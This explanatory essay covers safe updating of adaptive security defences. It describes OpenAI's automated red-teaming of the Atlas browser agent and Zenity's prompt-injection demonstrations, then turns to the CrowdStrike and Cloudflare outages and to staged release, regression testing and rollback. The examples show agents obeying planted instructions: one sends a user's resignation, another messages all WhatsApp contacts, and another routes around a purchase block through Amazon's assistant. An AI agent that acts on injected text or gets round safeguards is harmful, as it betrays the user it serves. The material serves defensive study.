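Atlas was a web browser with an agent that could read pages, click and type for the user. Its main job was not security, but anyone who could put text on a page or in an email could try to inject instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company turned newly found attacks into an update that December:

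1. A language model, trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on the injection and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and repeats the test several times before submitting a final version.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
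4. Engineers use the attack records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions that the model reads, and other safeguards around it.
5. OpenAI releases the new version, which in this case went to all Atlas users.

In the published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some attacks the model found took dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

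The opponent behind the December update was therefore OpenAI's own model. OpenAI says it can also feed techniques from real attacks into the loop, which would make Atlas's defence respond to real opponents, but it gives no example.

OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but does not say how long it takes to release an update after discovering an attack. It reports no attack success rate before or after the update, no measure of benign utility and no test on older attacks. The account is good evidence that the loop exists and has produced a release, but the size of the improvement is unknown. The later figures for models trained against *GPT-Red* and its precursors are more detailed, though they also come from OpenAI.

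Researchers at an outside security firm, Zenity, showed that Atlas could still be manipulated, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. They asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden instructions on the sign-up page made it message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents they tested. Their demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often such attacks succeed.

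It also doesn't show whether the December update worked. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, but it may have run the tests before or after the update. OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections, while SecurityWeek wrote that the weaknesses remained unpatched. Outsiders can no longer check by repeating the attack on Atlas. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, and many of its features moved to a Chrome extension.

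### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

A fast defensive update can do more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

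No learning agent was involved. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor's AI models ship with new versions of the software. Engineers write the rules for detecting newly observed attacker behaviour, and the company delivers these faster by sending them to sensors that are already running. It sent the 19 July update this way to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

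The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a template for rules about attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first several updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field. The program that checked rules before release also expected 21 values, so it approved the rule. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

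The fast path had seemed safe after the earlier updates, but none of them had used the faulty field. An agent that writes its own rules could reach an untested part of its software in the same way, without an engineer deciding when.

### A bot detector's five-minute updates

A failure at Cloudflare was more closely related to machine learning. Cloudflare handles traffic to its customers' websites, and one of its models scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains that every five minutes a database query rebuilds the list of features the model uses, and that the company sends the list to its entire network so that it can react quickly to new bots. Cloudflare doesn't say that it retrains the model that often.

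On 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions filled the model's list of features with duplicates. The list normally had about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic failed. The cause was neither an attack nor anything the model had learned.

For a while, only some of the database's machines had the new permissions, so good and bad lists alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away many legitimate visitors. A learning agent that gradually became too strict could cause the same kind of failure, which is harder to notice than a crash.

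### Releasing an update safely

After its July update crashed 8.5 million machines, CrowdStrike changed how it releases detection rules. It now tests each new rule in small-scale trials, called canary tests, and then releases it to successively larger groups of machines. It waits at each stage to check for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the rules. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them.

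Staged release works well for catching faults that appear quickly. But if an update makes a detector stop recognizing an old attack, the company will find out before the next stage only if somebody uses that attack on the machines already updated. Staging also delays protection against the new attack for the remaining machines, so the length of each stage has to depend on how urgent the threat is.

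Before releasing an update, the operator can run it in shadow mode, where the new version processes real traffic but its decisions have no effect. Facebook did this on a separate set of servers, sending them an adjustable share of live traffic and measuring how quickly and reliably new models and features worked. Shadow mode is less informative against adaptive opponents because it tests the new policy on D(π_old), the attacks that the old policy provoked, whereas the new policy will face D(π_new) after release. A shadow defender that watched only the file server would do very well on last week's attacks, because no attacker would have had a reason to switch to payroll.

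Regression tests address forgetting directly. The operator keeps a collection of past attacks and ordinary tasks, runs every new version on all of them, and holds back any version whose results get worse. Huang and colleagues ran this type of test when they compared successive guards on attacks from earlier rounds. Some of the stored attacks should never enter training, or the test may only measure memorisation. The cases also have to vary. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all of which accepted anything in the field that later caused the crash. The company has since added tests that require a specific value in each field.

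If a bad update gets through anyway, the operator needs to be able to roll it back. Cloudflare's automated test detected trouble three minutes after customers began to see errors, but restoring most traffic took about three hours, largely because the engineers didn't know which component was at fault. They also had to stop the system from producing new lists before they installed an old one, because the next five-minute update could have replaced it with another bad list. Operators of a learning agent similarly have to pause learning when they restore earlier weights or rules, or the agent may relearn the mistake from the same data.

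A frozen fallback is a fixed version of the defence that the operator can switch to while the adaptive version is out of service. The fallback helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. During the outage, Cloudflare moved two of its services to an earlier version of its traffic software, which had the same problem with milder effects. The company now plans to add more switches that turn off individual features across its network, and to check its internally generated files more strictly.

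A fallback can also rely on controls that don't depend on a model's judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks the outgoing network requests an attacker would use to extract stolen data. An injection can still manipulate the model, but the model can't override the block. The setting also prevents ChatGPT from accessing connected services live or changing anything in them, so using it by default would severely limit an agent meant to act on the user's behalf.

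### What a fall in alerts can mean

After an update, an operator will naturally check whether the number of alerts has fallen. Suppose the two-server firm faced 100 attempted break-ins a month and its detector flagged 80 of them, but after an update it raised only 40 alerts a month. Any of the cases in the last three rows of the table would produce that drop.

| Situation | Attempts | Failed without an alert | Noticed | Missed |
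|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| The defence improved | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Half the attackers went elsewhere | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| The detector became half as sensitive | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

In the second row, the update repaired a flaw, and half the attempts now fail before they trigger an alert. The firm sees only the column of noticed attempts, so it can't tell whether the update worked or the detector now misses three times as many attacks as before.

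Attackers blocked on one route may reach the same target by another. Stein and colleagues observed that spam on Facebook generally moved to the channel that combined the weakest protection with the widest reach. Spam could therefore fall in one channel while users received as much as before overall. Similarly, when OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, Zenity's researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to do it, and the assistant complied. A log of blocked purchases would have recorded the block but not the workaround. If attackers move to a different firm, the first firm's records can't show the move.

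Facebook's system comes closer to a controlled comparison by withholding its response from a small holdout group of users and later comparing them with everyone else. For example, it can let through friend requests that a classifier has labelled unwanted and check whether the recipients reject them. This tests the classifier's positive labels but does not measure attacks it never flagged. Attackers can also distort the comparison. If they abandon the site because most users are protected, the holdout group becomes safer too, and the defence looks less useful than it is. It looks more useful than it is if they find the unprotected users and concentrate on them.

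Finding the missed attacks is even harder. If the firm's 60 missed attempts were spread among a million recorded events, an analyst who examined 1,000 events at random would find 0.06 of them on average. The firm could hire testers to attack it before and after the update, but this would show only whether the detector had become less sensitive to attacks the testers know. Some missed break-ins will be discovered later through the damage they cause. But if an intruder waits months before acting, a detector that updates weekly will have changed many times, and the firm will need saved copies and old logs to tell which version missed the break-in.
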